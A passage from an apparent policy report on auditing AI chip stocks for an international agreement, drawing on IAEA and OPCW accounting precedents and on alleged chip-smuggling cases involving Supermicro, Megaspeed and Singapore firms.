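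Warehouses need more attention than moving vehicles, because chips may sit there for weeks, giving a thief time to repack a crate. IAPS notes that location checks based on signal delay are of little use here, so inspectors would compare the warehouse's entry and exit logs with the dispatch notices, check seals and weigh crates. MIRI's draft would give inspectors access to transport hubs and their records. If a consignment stayed beyond the time limit, the owner would have to declare the warehouse as a storage site, and its chips would join the normal physical count.

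Baker would add video cameras throughout the journey and GPS devices on the vehicles. Inspections after arrival can also reveal thefts in transit, because a recipient who signed for missing chips could not show them to an inspector who asked for them by serial number.

### Trackers in server shipments

US authorities have reportedly tracked some AI chips in transit. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025) relays a Reuters report that US authorities hid location trackers in selected shipments of Dell and Super Micro servers containing Nvidia and AMD chips. The trackers were usually in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers, and some shipments had them in several places. Some were as big as a smartphone. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, who did not say which routes were involved. The US agencies that may have taken part declined to comment. According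 to OODA Loop's *US embeds trackers in AI chip shipments to catch diversions to China*, five other people in the server supply chain said they knew about the practice. American investigators have used trackers for decades to follow other restricted goods, such as aircraft parts.

The trackers were meant to help build criminal cases, for which a few in suspicious shipments are enough. An audit would need them in a random share of all shipments. By the sampling formula for datacenter inspections, if 5% of shipments carried trackers, a smuggler who diverted 20 shipments would have a 64% chance of taking at least one tracker. This assumes that the trackers keep working and the smuggler can't find them. A smuggler who expects a tracker can search the crate, or move the servers to another one and send the original packaging to the declared address. A tracker inside the server is harder to get rid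 of, but it doesn't reveal whether someone has removed the chips.

Hidden trackers would also be hard to reconcile with a treaty between rivals. A Chinese operator that found an American device inside a new server would have good reason to suspect it was a listening device, as would an American operator that found a Chinese one. Both governments could instead examine a common model, fix it to the outside of the crate and have the recipient remove it before the server enters the building. It would then track only the journey, which cameras and inspectors in datacenters can't observe.

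### Signed handovers

A chain of custody, meaning an unbroken record of who held a chip at each moment, is reliable only if the chip can be reliably identified. Labels are easy to copy, as the section on inspections explained, but makers can also write an electronic chip ID into the silicon during manufacture. Cankaya's *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips* describes a 2019 scheme by Zhang and Guin in which every company that passes a chip on adds its digital signature to this ID. The signatures form a chain from the fab to the datacenter, and a company can't later add or remove itself without breaking the chain.

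The scheme would work better in factories than in transit. Reading a chip's ID requires power, so a carrier can sign only for a sealed crate and has to trust the list of its contents. The server maker could read the IDs when it tests the finished machines, and the datacenter could read them again at installation. If the two readings matched, the datacenter would have received the same chips that the server maker tested.

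For chips already in circulation, Cankaya also suggests that TSMC use a Merkle tree to make its archive of chips produced in recent years tamper-evident. Cankaya is certain that TSMC still has this archive. A computer would turn each chip's record into a short code, combine the codes in pairs into new codes, and repeat the pairing until one code is left, which takes 20 rounds for a million chips. TSMC could give the final code to several governments now without showing them any of the records. If it opened the archive to auditors years later, they could recalculate the code and would notice if anyone had changed, added or deleted even one record.

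Publishing the code would be cheap, and TSMC could do it before any treaty existed. But it would protect the records only against changes made after that. If the archive had left out 10,000 chips from the beginning, the code would still match.

### Watching fabs, memory plants and packaging lines

A separate article in MIRI's draft would have the technical body follow every new AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared cluster. Monitoring would cover fabs, makers of high-bandwidth memory, testing, packaging and server assembly. AI chip production would have to stop at any plant where monitoring was impossible or not yet in place. The treaty's governing council could also cap annual production to keep countries from building up a stock of chips and then leaving the agreement. The draft defers the details of monitoring to an annex, so the following is only one way inspectors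 could do it.

Cameras in the fab would show how many boxes of wafers enter and leave the production line. Instruments on the printing machines, which Baker also proposes, would log how often the machines are used. If a design needs 80 printed layers, making 1,000 secret wafers would take 80,000 extra exposures. Inspectors could check what the fab prints by tracking the masks, the patterned plates through which the machines project each layer. Each chip design has its own set. If the inspectors locked up the masks for AI chips and logged every use, the fab couldn't switch a line from phone processors to AI chips without taking out a logged set or obtaining a secret copy. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) mentions fab inspections for both purposes, to make sure that a plant stays below a maximum number of chips and that it produces only authorised designs.

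Bare dies are easy to smuggle out of a fab. An H100 die weighs about 1.5 grams, so 10,000 of them weigh 15 kilograms. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, American and Soviet inspectors at the gates of missile plants could check any vehicle large enough to carry a missile. Inspectors at a fab would have to search items as small as briefcases.

But stolen dies are useless without memory and packaging, which inspectors can monitor separately. The website for the 2025 book If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, therefore suggests starting with memory plants, fabs that make processor dies and later production steps, along with key inputs such as the most advanced printing machines. It estimates that two or three plants could run the manufacturing process used for most AI chips at the time of writing. That number may change as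 designers move to newer processes.

At the memory plant, inspectors would count the stacks that pass the final test and match each delivery with a receipt from a packaging plant. They would also need to know how many stacks companies already held when the agreement began. A state that had stockpiled 500,000 stacks beforehand could make 100,000 H100-type chips without buying more memory. Some AI chips, such as those of the American companies Cerebras and Groq, have relied on memory built into the processor itself, so inspectors could detect them only by monitoring the fab.

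The packaging line is the best single place to count chips, because it combines dies and memory into a finished product. Inspectors could record each chip's ID and cryptographic key after the final test, before the chip goes elsewhere. Later inspectors would then not have to work out which chips are genuine.

The treaty describes in two ways how easy it would be to recognise an AI chip at this stage. One passage says that outward appearance reveals little about what a chip does, and another says that AI chips are easy to tell apart by their large memory and specialised arithmetic units. These can both be true, because an inspector can see the memory stacks on an unfinished package but needs the design files or a performance test to learn about the arithmetic units. Looking at the package would not be enough to identify a chip designed to look like something else.

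*How to Catch a GPU* argues that chip tracking, transfer restrictions and control of fabs would be technically sufficient today. If monitoring failed, governments could still halt production because there are so few plants to close. The paper predicts that secret fabs for advanced AI chips will remain infeasible in the coming years, since such plants are too large and complex to build unnoticed. Secret fabs would become a greater concern if smaller or simpler chips were enough for dangerous projects.

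A halt in production would also be easier to verify than a production figure. *Technical Requirements* suggests using satellite images and electricity measurements to confirm that a fab is closed. But a halt would mean no new chips for permitted uses, and if the fab kept making phone processors, inspectors would still have to check that it made nothing else.

### What happens to rejected dies

Rejected dies are normally scrap that there is little reason to keep, but in an audit they are evidence of a fab's yield. If inspectors asked to see the rejects from the fab in the earlier example, which understated its yield by five percentage points, it would be 3,150 short for every 1,000 wafers.

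MIRI's draft would treat broken and defective chips as working ones until inspectors had certified their destruction, and would forbid owners to salvage parts without permission. Applying the same rule to dies would prevent a fab from removing good dies from the count by recording them as defective. But at a yield of 70%, it would inflate the number of chips in production by more than 40%. It makes more sense to keep each rejected die in a separate account until someone destroys it under supervision.

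The fab could still fill the gap with dummies, or mix good dies with the bad ones and collect the good ones later. Inspectors can test a random sample to catch this. If 5% of the supposed rejects work, 59 tests give a 95% chance of finding at least one working die, by the same formula as for missing chips in a datacenter. The inspectors would need to agree with the maker on what counts as working, because a government building a secret cluster would probably accept dies that had failed as H100s.

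### When the factories are in Taiwan

Even if the United States and China reached an agreement, inspectors would need Taiwan's permission to enter TSMC's plants there. *How to Catch a GPU* assesses only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are likely to be the main obstacles here. Taiwan would have to admit inspectors who report to Beijing, directly or through an international body, to the factories on which its economy depends. Beijing would object to any document that treated Taiwan as a state.

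The IAEA's inspections of nuclear facilities in Taiwan, which is not a member, are a precedent for addressing the second problem. They take place under an arrangement that also involves the United States. A chip agreement could similarly use inspectors from countries that both sides accept. TSMC could also agree by contract to share production totals and dispatch notices, but a contract gives inspectors no power to search a building if the company refuses.

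Taiwan's participation would be particularly valuable to China. The United States can already use its export rules to demand a good deal of information from TSMC, but China can't. Without access to the plants, either directly or through inspectors it trusts, China would have to rely on figures that the United States had seen first.

If Taiwan stayed out, the two governments could start counting when a chip first reached their territory. Each importer would announce the deliveries it expected and sign for them on arrival, and the other government could compare these notices with carriers' records. The receipt rule would no longer cover the whole journey, because the chips would start on the account of a sender that had declared nothing. A shipment from Taiwan straight to a secret buyer would appear in neither government's figures unless TSMC, a carrier or an intelligence service reported it.

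MIRI's draft would put pressure on any producer that stayed out of the agreement by making member countries refuse most sales of chip-making equipment to it. TSMC depends on Dutch printing machines, so this could be a serious threat if the Netherlands joined. The pressure would take time to work because the machines already in Taiwan would keep running.

Even with Taiwan's full cooperation, inspectors there would see only part of the process. Memory comes largely from South Korea, and a wafer made in Arizona may go to Taiwan for packaging. The American account would then list the wafer as shipped, and the Taiwanese account would list it as received and later made into chips. TSMC may also misidentify a customer, as it did when Huawei obtained dies through other firms. An inspector at the plant would have counted those dies correctly but recorded the wrong destination.

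## How well has this kind of accounting worked for nuclear material and chemicals?

Two international bodies have long compared countries' records of nuclear material and chemicals, though no countries have compared their records of AI chips. The IAEA checks whether reported shipments of nuclear material match reported receipts. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty banning these weapons, compares countries' declared chemical exports with other countries' declared imports. The IAEA has also had to work out how much nuclear material some countries made before its inspectors arrived, which is similar to establishing how many chips a country holds on the first day of an agreement.

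### Matching shipments of nuclear material

When nuclear material moves between two sites, the sender and the recipient each report the transfer to their own government, which passes the report to the IAEA. IAEA software then looks for pairs of reports that describe the same transfer. *Best Practices for NPT Transit Matching* (Gilligan, Snow and colleagues, 2016) gives a total of about 900,000 reported transactions a year, of which about 500,000 were transfers. The software could match about 95% of the transfers within a country but only about 25% of those between countries. IAEA staff match the rest by hand, according to *Transit Matching Blockchain Prototype* (Frazar, Joslyn and colleagues, 2019). If one transfer in ten crossed a border, staff would have to match about 22,500 domestic and 37,500 international transfers by hand each year.

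Records of a transfer can fail to match automatically even when no material is missing. Often the recipient has renamed the batch, reported its own weight instead of the sender's, split one shipment into several batches or combined several into one. At a 2016 workshop held by Gilligan and colleagues, officials discussed what a government should do if it had reported an export and the ship then broke down and came back. They also considered an export whose listed recipient was a facility that had already closed. Some reporting by countries with nuclear weapons is voluntary, so one side may report a transfer that the other leaves out.

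The proposed remedies are mostly simple. Recipients should first report the sender's batch name and weight, then submit corrections. Each government should have a permanent email address so that queries don't get lost when an official changes jobs. Gilligan and colleagues also say governments should not accept mismatches that stay open for months, years or even decades. *The Application of Expert System Techniques to International Transit Matching* (Costantini, 1990) already blamed inconsistent national reporting for the amount of manual work.

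Frazar and colleagues built a prototype shared ledger that would try to match each report as soon as a government posted it. It could also score each match to help inspectors decide what to look at. They tested it only on simulated reports and left out changes that a facility makes to its batches after delivery. They acknowledge that existing workflow software could also provide the faster matching and the scores. A ledger's particular advantage is that nobody could secretly alter the match history.

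Slow matching matters because goods can be stolen in transit. The American Nuclear Society's *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* reports that the IAEA's database contains 730 thefts or attempted thefts of radioactive material from 1993 to 2025. Almost 55% happened during transport, and in most of those cases nobody has recovered the material. The database also covers radioactive sources from hospitals and industry, so most of these cases did not involve material for bombs.

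### Imports and exports of chemicals

The chemical weapons treaty divides chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no civilian use. Schedule 2 chemicals have some civilian uses, and industry makes Schedule 3 chemicals, such as phosgene, in large quantities. Each country declares how much of each Schedule 2 and 3 chemical it imported and exported the previous year.

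These declarations disagree more often than not. According to OPCW (2025), countries reported 1,613 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members in 2023. Of these, 807 were above the threshold for mandatory declaration, and 567 of those (70%) had discrepancies. The discrepancies involved 89 of the organisation's 193 member countries.

Guidance from OPCW (2022) defines a discrepancy as a difference larger than the declaration threshold, which is 30 tonnes a year for Schedule 3 chemicals, so small rounding errors do not explain the discrepancies. The guidance is meant to help governments identify the cause and report it on a standard form. In some cases, one government has failed to declare the transfer. In others, the two governments use different rules for mixtures, or the goods passed through a third country and each side named a different trading partner. A shipment that leaves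 in December and arrives in January can also be counted in different years. The OPCW says it is following up the discrepancies with the countries concerned, but its annual report gives neither the tonnage in dispute nor the number of cases it has resolved.

The figures for Schedule 1 chemicals are much better. In 2023, the sending and receiving countries both notified the OPCW of 28 of the 29 transfers and declared them afterwards. Only the receiving country reported the remaining transfer. Countries have to notify the OPCW before each Schedule 1 transfer, normally 30 days ahead, whereas for the other chemicals they add up a year's trade and declare the total. There are also far fewer Schedule 1 transfers, and governments watch them closely, so individual notices may not fully explain the better figures.

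High rates of honest error make cheating harder to find. Suppose ten of 1,000 transfers involve diversion, and all ten produce a mismatch. If 70% of the 990 honest transfers also produce a mismatch, auditors have to investigate 703 cases to find the ten. If only 3% do, they have to investigate about 40.

Site inspections find faulty declarations as well. OPCW inspectors made 200 visits to chemical plants in 2024 and recommended in 108 cases that the country add information to its declaration. Three of the plants turned out not to qualify for inspection, because of errors in the declarations. No visit left the inspectors uncertain about whether the plant was complying, though 11 raised issues that needed further attention.

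### South Africa's enriched uranium

South Africa secretly built six nuclear bombs, dismantled them and joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. It then had to declare all its nuclear material to the IAEA. The hardest part to check was highly enriched uranium, the material in the bombs, because a pilot plant had been producing it since 1978 without inspectors present.

The inspectors went through the plant's old operating and accounting records. Uranium-235, the kind of uranium a bomb needs, makes up about 0.7% of natural uranium, and enrichment concentrates it without creating or destroying any. The amount that goes into a plant therefore has to equal the amount in the product, the waste and what remains in the equipment. When the inspectors added up the figures for the plant's whole history, some uranium-235 appeared to be missing. The IAEA kept the quantities confidential.

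South African staff helped the inspectors go through the records in more detail. In September 1993, about two years after South Africa first declared its stock, the IAEA said it was reasonable to conclude that the amount the plant could have produced was consistent with the declaration. By then the government had admitted to the bomb programme, and inspectors had also audited the transfers of uranium between the plant's operator and the state arms company. The IAEA took until 2010 to reach the broader conclusion that all nuclear material in the country was in peaceful use.

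The inspectors succeeded largely because South Africa wanted them to. It opened its sites, let them talk to the staff, and still had detailed production records that the plant had kept for its own use. The government had destroyed many of the bomb designs, but the uranium balance depended less on those.

### North Korea and Syria

In its first declaration to the IAEA, in May 1992, North Korea said it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium from damaged reactor fuel in a single operation in 1990. Inspectors checked this claim by taking samples at the plant, including swabs from work areas.

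One form of plutonium, plutonium-241, gradually turns into americium-241. Chemical separation removes the americium, so the amount that has built up since shows when the separation took place. Ignoring the much slower decay of the americium itself, the time is

t = ln(1 + r) / λ,

where r is the number of americium-241 atoms per plutonium-241 atom and λ is the decay rate, about 0.0485 a year. A ratio of 0.10 means that someone separated the plutonium about two years ago, and a ratio of 0.16 means about three.

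The samples showed that North Korea had separated plutonium at least three times, in 1989, 1990 and 1991. The waste also did not match the declared plutonium. North Korea had to have more plutonium than it had declared, but the samples could not show whether the difference was grams or kilograms.

In February 1993, the IAEA asked to inspect two sites that it suspected of holding undeclared waste. North Korea refused, and the IAEA reported the country to the UN Security Council that April. In 1994, the operators unloaded the reactor's fuel in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about its history. North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records in 2008, but negotiations collapsed that year over how to verify its nuclear activities. Nobody has resolved the discrepancy, and North Korea began testing nuclear weapons in 2006.

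Baker recounts how outside records helped expose a false account from Syria when the IAEA investigated whether the country had been building a secret reactor. Syria said it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiotherapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents gave the purpose as acid filtration. Syria had also stopped the deliveries after the building that the IAEA suspected of being a reactor was destroyed. The mismatch was only one piece of the evidence that led the IAEA to conclude that the building was very likely a reactor.

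Syria first declared its chemical weapons in 2013, and checking that declaration has taken even longer. An OPCW team was still trying to resolve gaps in it when the country's president fled in December 2024. More than ten years of questions had not revealed the full extent of the programme, but the OPCW expected the change of government to let it find out.

### Missing plutonium at Tokai

In *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?*, Lyman (2005) argues that accounting for material in declared facilities still matters, although the North Korean crisis and others drew attention to secret ones. Two plants at Tokai in Japan show how difficult this accounting can be even when the government cooperates.

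One of the plants made reactor fuel from plutonium powder. By 1994, after about six years of operation, its records listed about 70 kilograms more plutonium than anyone could find in the normal stock. The IAEA estimates that one bomb requires 8 kilograms, so the missing plutonium was enough for eight. The operator and the IAEA said it was dust stuck inside the sealed boxes where staff handled plutonium. The operator cleaned and replaced equipment, at a reported cost of about $100 million, and by late 1996 had reduced the difference to less than 10 kilograms.

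The other plant separated plutonium from used reactor fuel. In January 2003, Japan announced that over 25 years the plant had obtained 206 kilograms less plutonium than calculated, a shortfall of about 3%. By April the government had reduced the figure to 59 kilograms. It said that more plutonium had gone into waste than it had allowed for, that some had decayed, and that the calculations had overestimated how much was in the fuel.

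The shortfall averages about 8 kilograms a year, which is hard to distinguish from measurement error in any one year. Over a longer period it stands out. The plant handled roughly 276 kilograms of plutonium a year, so an independent error of 1% would be about 3 kilograms a year, and over 25 years such errors would typically add up to

3 × √25 = 15 kilograms.

A difference of 206 kilograms therefore had to have a systematic cause. The cause could have been faulty calculations or steady theft, and no one could tell which from the total alone.

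Nobody has found evidence that anyone diverted plutonium from either plant. The accounts alone could not have ruled out diversion, but the inspectors also had cameras, seals and their own measurements.

### Which of these problems would chips have?

Serial numbers would make batches much less of a problem. Powder from two containers can't be separated into its original batches once it is mixed, but chips keep their identities even when a server maker divides a delivery of 8,000 among 1,000 servers. Nuclear accountants would like their material to be easier to identify too. In *Correlating Container IDs with Batch Names*, Whitaker, Gilligan and Oakberg (2015) study how linking containers to batch names could make matching faster.

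An agreement gains this advantage only if it uses the serial numbers. If governments exchanged only annual totals of chip imports and exports, their figures would probably have many of the same mismatches as the chemical declarations. The 14-day transfer notices in MIRI's draft treaty are closer to the system for Schedule 1 chemicals, where countries' records seem to match much better, though on a far smaller scale.

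The number of transfers would be manageable if chips travelled in large consignments. The 600 transfers a month in the earlier example come to 7,200 a year, compared with the 500,000 that the IAEA handles. A separate report for every eight-chip server would mean 1.8 million reports a year, so one report per consignment makes more sense.

Datacenters would mostly avoid Tokai's problem, because finished chips do not collect inside equipment the way dust does. Fabs would have a similar problem, because their yields are uncertain. If a fab made 10 million dies and auditors knew its yield only to within one percentage point, their count of working dies could be off by up to 100,000. If the fab understated its yield slightly every month, the discrepancy might show up only in totals kept over several years, as at Tokai.

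Inspectors also could not use the method that exposed North Korea, because chips do not leave particles that show when they were made or that they were once in a room. If a state emptied a secret datacenter, inspectors might still find racks, cooling pipes and a large power supply, but these would not prove which chips had been there. South Africa's case suggests that inspectors would instead need original production logs, interviews with engineers and access to the plants.

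Chips are also more often privately owned than weapons material, and their owners routinely buy, rent, repair and resell them. Auditors would have to deal with many companies that had never kept records for inspectors, much as the OPCW relies on governments to collect figures from chemical firms. But these companies have a commercial reason to track their equipment, since a single server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

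The largest difference may be how quickly auditors need an answer. The main form of plutonium in bombs has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a few missing kilograms from 1989 are still dangerous. Hidden chips lose much of their value within several years, at least if the agreement allows countries to keep building better ones, but the inspected state could use them to train a forbidden model in the meantime. South Africa's discrepancy took about two years to settle with the government's help, and a chip audit that took as long could reach the right answer after the training run was over.

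### What Baker and Krawec conclude

Baker is fairly optimistic about the nuclear record. The strongest systems for preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, limiting American and Russian arsenals and detecting nuclear tests have had no known major failures, and they caught the few known attempts at serious violations. Earlier, weaker systems did fail. The IAEA originally concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones, including in Iraq, which nearly built a bomb in the early 1990s. Governments then wrote a stronger agreement that gives the IAEA more access to undeclared sites in countries that adopt it. The agency still depends on national intelligence agencies for tips about where to look, which Baker considers irreplaceable.

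This record contains few attempts to cheat, and it leaves out any violation that nobody discovered. It shows that states can agree to intrusive inspections and that these inspections sometimes work, but not how often they would catch a determined cheater.

Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, the main foreseeable problems of checking AI chips would be no worse than those states have already managed with nuclear weapons. Researchers would need to develop ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets, at an acceptable price. Governments would need to set up a limited inspection system early, with legal powers they could quickly extend, because the strongest nuclear systems all grew out of weaker ones. But Baker notes that uranium and plutonium are unusually easy to track because they are rare and radioactive, and that governments currently treat AI security as a lower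 priority, so they may accept less inspection.

Krawec examines 24 of the IAEA's tools and is more cautious. She rates the itemised hardware list, the tool a chip count needs most, as hard to introduce for now. She would start with a public database of news, company announcements, patents and shipping information, which researchers could build without anyone's permission. She rates voluntary reporting by AI companies as somewhere between the two in difficulty.

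Baker and Krawec mostly answer different questions. Baker asks what states could verify if they prepared and had the political will, whereas Krawec puts more weight on what people could do soon. But they differ on where to begin, with Baker wanting an early system with legal powers and Krawec favouring steps that need none. The IAEA's experience supports Baker on matching records. Voluntary reports can tell outsiders a good deal about one company's chips, but auditors can't check a seller's figures against the buyer's if the buyer doesn't report any.

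## What do chip-smuggling cases show about records and inspections?

Governments and companies have already had to trace particular AI chips, mostly because smugglers have allegedly given sellers false documents to evade US export controls. By mid-November 2026, US authorities had charged 17 people in six investigations with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of chips, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026), a commentary on a joint statement by the US Commerce and Justice departments. Much of what is known about these cases comes from charges and press reports, not court findings.

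### Supermicro: replicas in a warehouse

In March 2026, US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker with conspiring to send servers containing restricted chips to China. The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations without naming the manufacturer or the buyer, but press reports name both. Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*, which draws on Bloomberg, identifies the buyer as OBON, a company in Bangkok. Supermicro is not a defendant. The Stack reports that the company said the alleged conduct broke its policies and compliance controls.

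The purchase orders named the Thai company, and other documents stated that it would use the servers itself. Prosecutors allege that the defendants arranged the orders and helped write the false documents. The servers went from the United States to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to the buyer in Southeast Asia. There, a logistics firm allegedly put them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The seller's and buyer's figures could still have matched, as they could with any pass-through company.

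According to the Justice Department, the buyer purchased $2.5 billion of goods in total in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors give a specific figure only for part of what they say went to China, at least $510 million over roughly three weeks from late April 2025. Many accounts, including Epoch AI's, give the full $2.5 billion as the value of the diverted goods. In a separate Taiwanese case, 74 servers were worth nearly $40 million, or about $540,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 940 servers.

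Supermicro's compliance team audited the buyer's stock in August 2025, about three months after those shipments. Prosecutors allege that the defendants had filled the storage sites with thousands of non-working replicas. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), which cites the indictment, adds that the US Commerce Department planned its own check in December 2025. Surveillance cameras allegedly recorded the broker and an associate relabelling some of the same replicas for that check. The Justice Department's press release does not give the results of the two inspections or explain why investigators first became suspicious.

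Trying to run even a few servers would probably have exposed the replicas, but checking only the boxes and labels of a larger sample would not have. If nine in ten were replicas, a random pick of two servers would have had a 99% chance of including at least one replica. A warehouse may lack the power and cooling for this test, so the inspectors might have had to take the chosen servers to a datacenter.

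Someone could also have asked beforehand where the buyer planned to install the servers. Officials told Bloomberg that hosting them would have taken about 100 megawatts of datacenter space, which the buyer did not have. All the AI datacenters running in Thailand totaled only a few hundred megawatts. Nvidia disputes that this was a warning sign, and says that start-ups use servers to raise money for datacenter space. That may be true of some buyers, so an audit could accept the purchase but require the buyer to name a site and install the servers by a certain date.

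A check before delivery did stop another large order, according to Help Net Security's *Mission to smuggle $170 million worth of AI tech to China collapsed* (2026). In October 2023, a man who claimed to represent a Thai company ordered 750 servers, 600 of them with restricted chips, and certified that they were not for China. He had paid more than $20 million by January 2024. But during a compliance review, the chip manufacturer could not verify a legitimate user in Thailand, and the sale fell through. In April he tried and failed to buy 500 servers through a second Thai company. US authorities have charged him and two other men. As the second attempt shows, a rejected buyer can easily try again under a new company name, so sellers would need to share the names of the people behind rejected orders.

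### When the inspectors work for the seller

Nvidia requires buyers of its high-end servers to certify how and where they will use them, and to accept in-person inspections. But GZERO Media reports that local sales staff at Nvidia and Supermicro, who have an interest in making the sale, often carry out these inspections. Prosecutors have accused some inspectors of conspiring with smugglers.

Insiders allegedly took part in the Taiwanese case. In August 2026, prosecutors there charged nine people, including an Nvidia employee, over the 74 servers, which contained Nvidia's Blackwell chips. *Nvidia ignored warning signs as Chinese chip smuggling fears rose*, a New York Times investigation reprinted in The Business Times, says that prosecutors also accused the group of working with Supermicro staff. The smugglers allegedly moved the servers as ordinary freight, by sea, air and lorry, and asked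 a driver to bring a forklift, although Nvidia's chief executive had argued that such systems were too big and heavy to smuggle.

A verifier therefore shouldn't treat a seller's inspection as an independent physical count, because even honest employees would be checking a sale their own company wanted to make. In an audit, the seller's employees could supply the serial numbers and explain the equipment, while the verifier's inspectors chose which servers to test and ran the tests.

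### Megaspeed: several totals but no balance

Megaspeed is a Singapore-based company that rents out computing power from datacenters in Malaysia and elsewhere. Since 2024, US authorities have been investigating whether it diverted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the joint statement of November 2026 announced no charges against it.

C4ADS cites $4.6 billion in hardware imports by Megaspeed from 2022 to 2025, but internal documents that Reuters reviewed list $13.3 billion in contracts for 2024 and 2025, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*. The $8.7 billion difference does not mean that chips are missing, because the 110 contract approvals in the documents cover loans and datacenter agreements as well as equipment, and contracted goods may arrive later or never. The documents do not show hardware reaching China.

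Adding up contracts could also count the same equipment twice. One entry is a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems, and another is an order of $1.52 billion for 440. Both come to about $3.45 million per system, which suggests that the systems are whole racks rather than single servers. If a customer paid a deposit for racks that Megaspeed then ordered from a supplier, the two contracts would cover the same racks. An auditor would need delivery notes and serial numbers to check whether this happened.

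Shipping records conflicted more directly with Nvidia's sales controls. According to the joint statement, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025. Yet hardware worth more than $800 million reached Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary between October 2025 and February 2026, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia hardware worth $800 million reached a firm*, which relays the New York Times investigation. The records listed most of it as containing Blackwell chips. The Times showed some of the records to Nvidia, which has not explained the shipments.

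The hardware may have come from server makers, whose deliveries would continue even if Nvidia blocked its own direct sales. To find those deliveries, Nvidia would have had to compare its list with the server makers' and carriers' records. US investigators evidently saw the same problem, because in May 2025 they had asked Nvidia for records of both direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.

Inspections of Megaspeed did not establish where its chips were. A US official inspected its Malaysian datacenter in September 2024, according to Tayyar's *لغز Megaspeed هل وجدت الصين طريقاً سرياً إلى رقائق إنفيديا*, an Arabic account of New York Times reporting. Officials worried that Nvidia equipment was still in its original boxes and might be moved after the visit. They suspected that some chips had already gone to China but had no conclusive evidence. According to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says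 it cooperated with US inspections*, Megaspeed says that inspections and reviews by US and Malaysian authorities and by Nvidia found no evidence of illicit transfers.

Both accounts could be true, because inspectors may find nothing wrong at a site without accounting for every chip the owner bought. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* notes that Megaspeed has not disclosed how many chips it owns or what the US inspectors examined. Without knowing how many chips Megaspeed owns, outsiders cannot calculate whether any are missing.

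On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed announced that an American law firm would carry out a full inventory of its chips. In early December, it told the New York Times only that an internal investigation was under way. An inventory commissioned by the company under investigation would be most useful if it listed serial numbers that others could compare with suppliers' records and check on site.

Malaysia has spent months examining whether Megaspeed's subsidiary exported any of the hardware it imported, but has not reached a conclusion. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the hardware had left the country. On 23 November, the US Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six linked companies on a trade blacklist, so suppliers need a licence to sell them American goods, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The US government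 can blacklist a company without proving in court that any chip reached China.

### A serial number in Shanghai

Some restricted chips did turn up in China, at a Shanghai datacenter with ties to Megaspeed's former chairwoman. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* describes how Bloomberg found them through loan documents. A Chinese firm had offered a rack with 72 Blackwell chips as collateral for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the filings gave the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number in a public warranty database and learned that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made it.

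Gigabyte would not say who had bought the rack or when, citing company policy, but said it follows the applicable laws. Nobody has publicly shown how the rack reached Shanghai or that Megaspeed was involved in sending it there.

The easiest step in the trace would have been to check Gigabyte's sales ledger, which would probably have named the first buyer. An auditor could then have followed the sales one by one, checking whether each company had a receipt from the next holder. Bloomberg already had a serial number from inside China, which was the hardest part to get, but it had no right to see the ledger.

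### Singapore: the end user who resold

Singapore's case began with an anonymous tip. In February 2025, police and customs officers raided 22 locations, and prosecutors charged three men with fraud. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges For Offences* (2026) describes the accusations as of July 2026. Between November 2023 and February 2025, officers of the Aperia group of companies allegedly told Dell, Supermicro and Asus that an Aperia company would be the end user of the servers they bought.

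The contradiction is in later sales. On 13 November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth person, an officer of two other companies, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. According to CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy*, the two companies acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025. The cases are pending, and the fifth defendant is due back in court on 4 January 2027. The charges concern fraud and the proceeds of crime, not breaches of US export controls.

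The number of AI chips involved is uncertain because the authorities do not claim that every server had Nvidia chips, according to Fakti's *Fifth Defendant in Nvidia Chip Case in Singapore*. If all 917 servers had held eight chips, there would have been 7,336. The article puts the servers' total value at over $100 million, or about $109,000 each. At the prices used earlier, an eight-chip H100 server would cost about $276,000, and 917 of them about $253 million. Many of the servers were therefore probably cheaper machines, unless the true total was far above $100 million.

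An auditor with the suppliers' records and Aperia's sales ledger could have found the alleged fraud without opening a server. The suppliers listed Aperia as the end user, while the ledger should have recorded 41 sales to someone else, averaging 22 servers each. Checking whether Aperia still had the servers would also have raised suspicion. By December 2024, Nvidia had asked Dell and Supermicro to make such checks on customers in Southeast Asia, according to Bangkok Post's *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments*. Aperia's alleged sales continued for about two more months.

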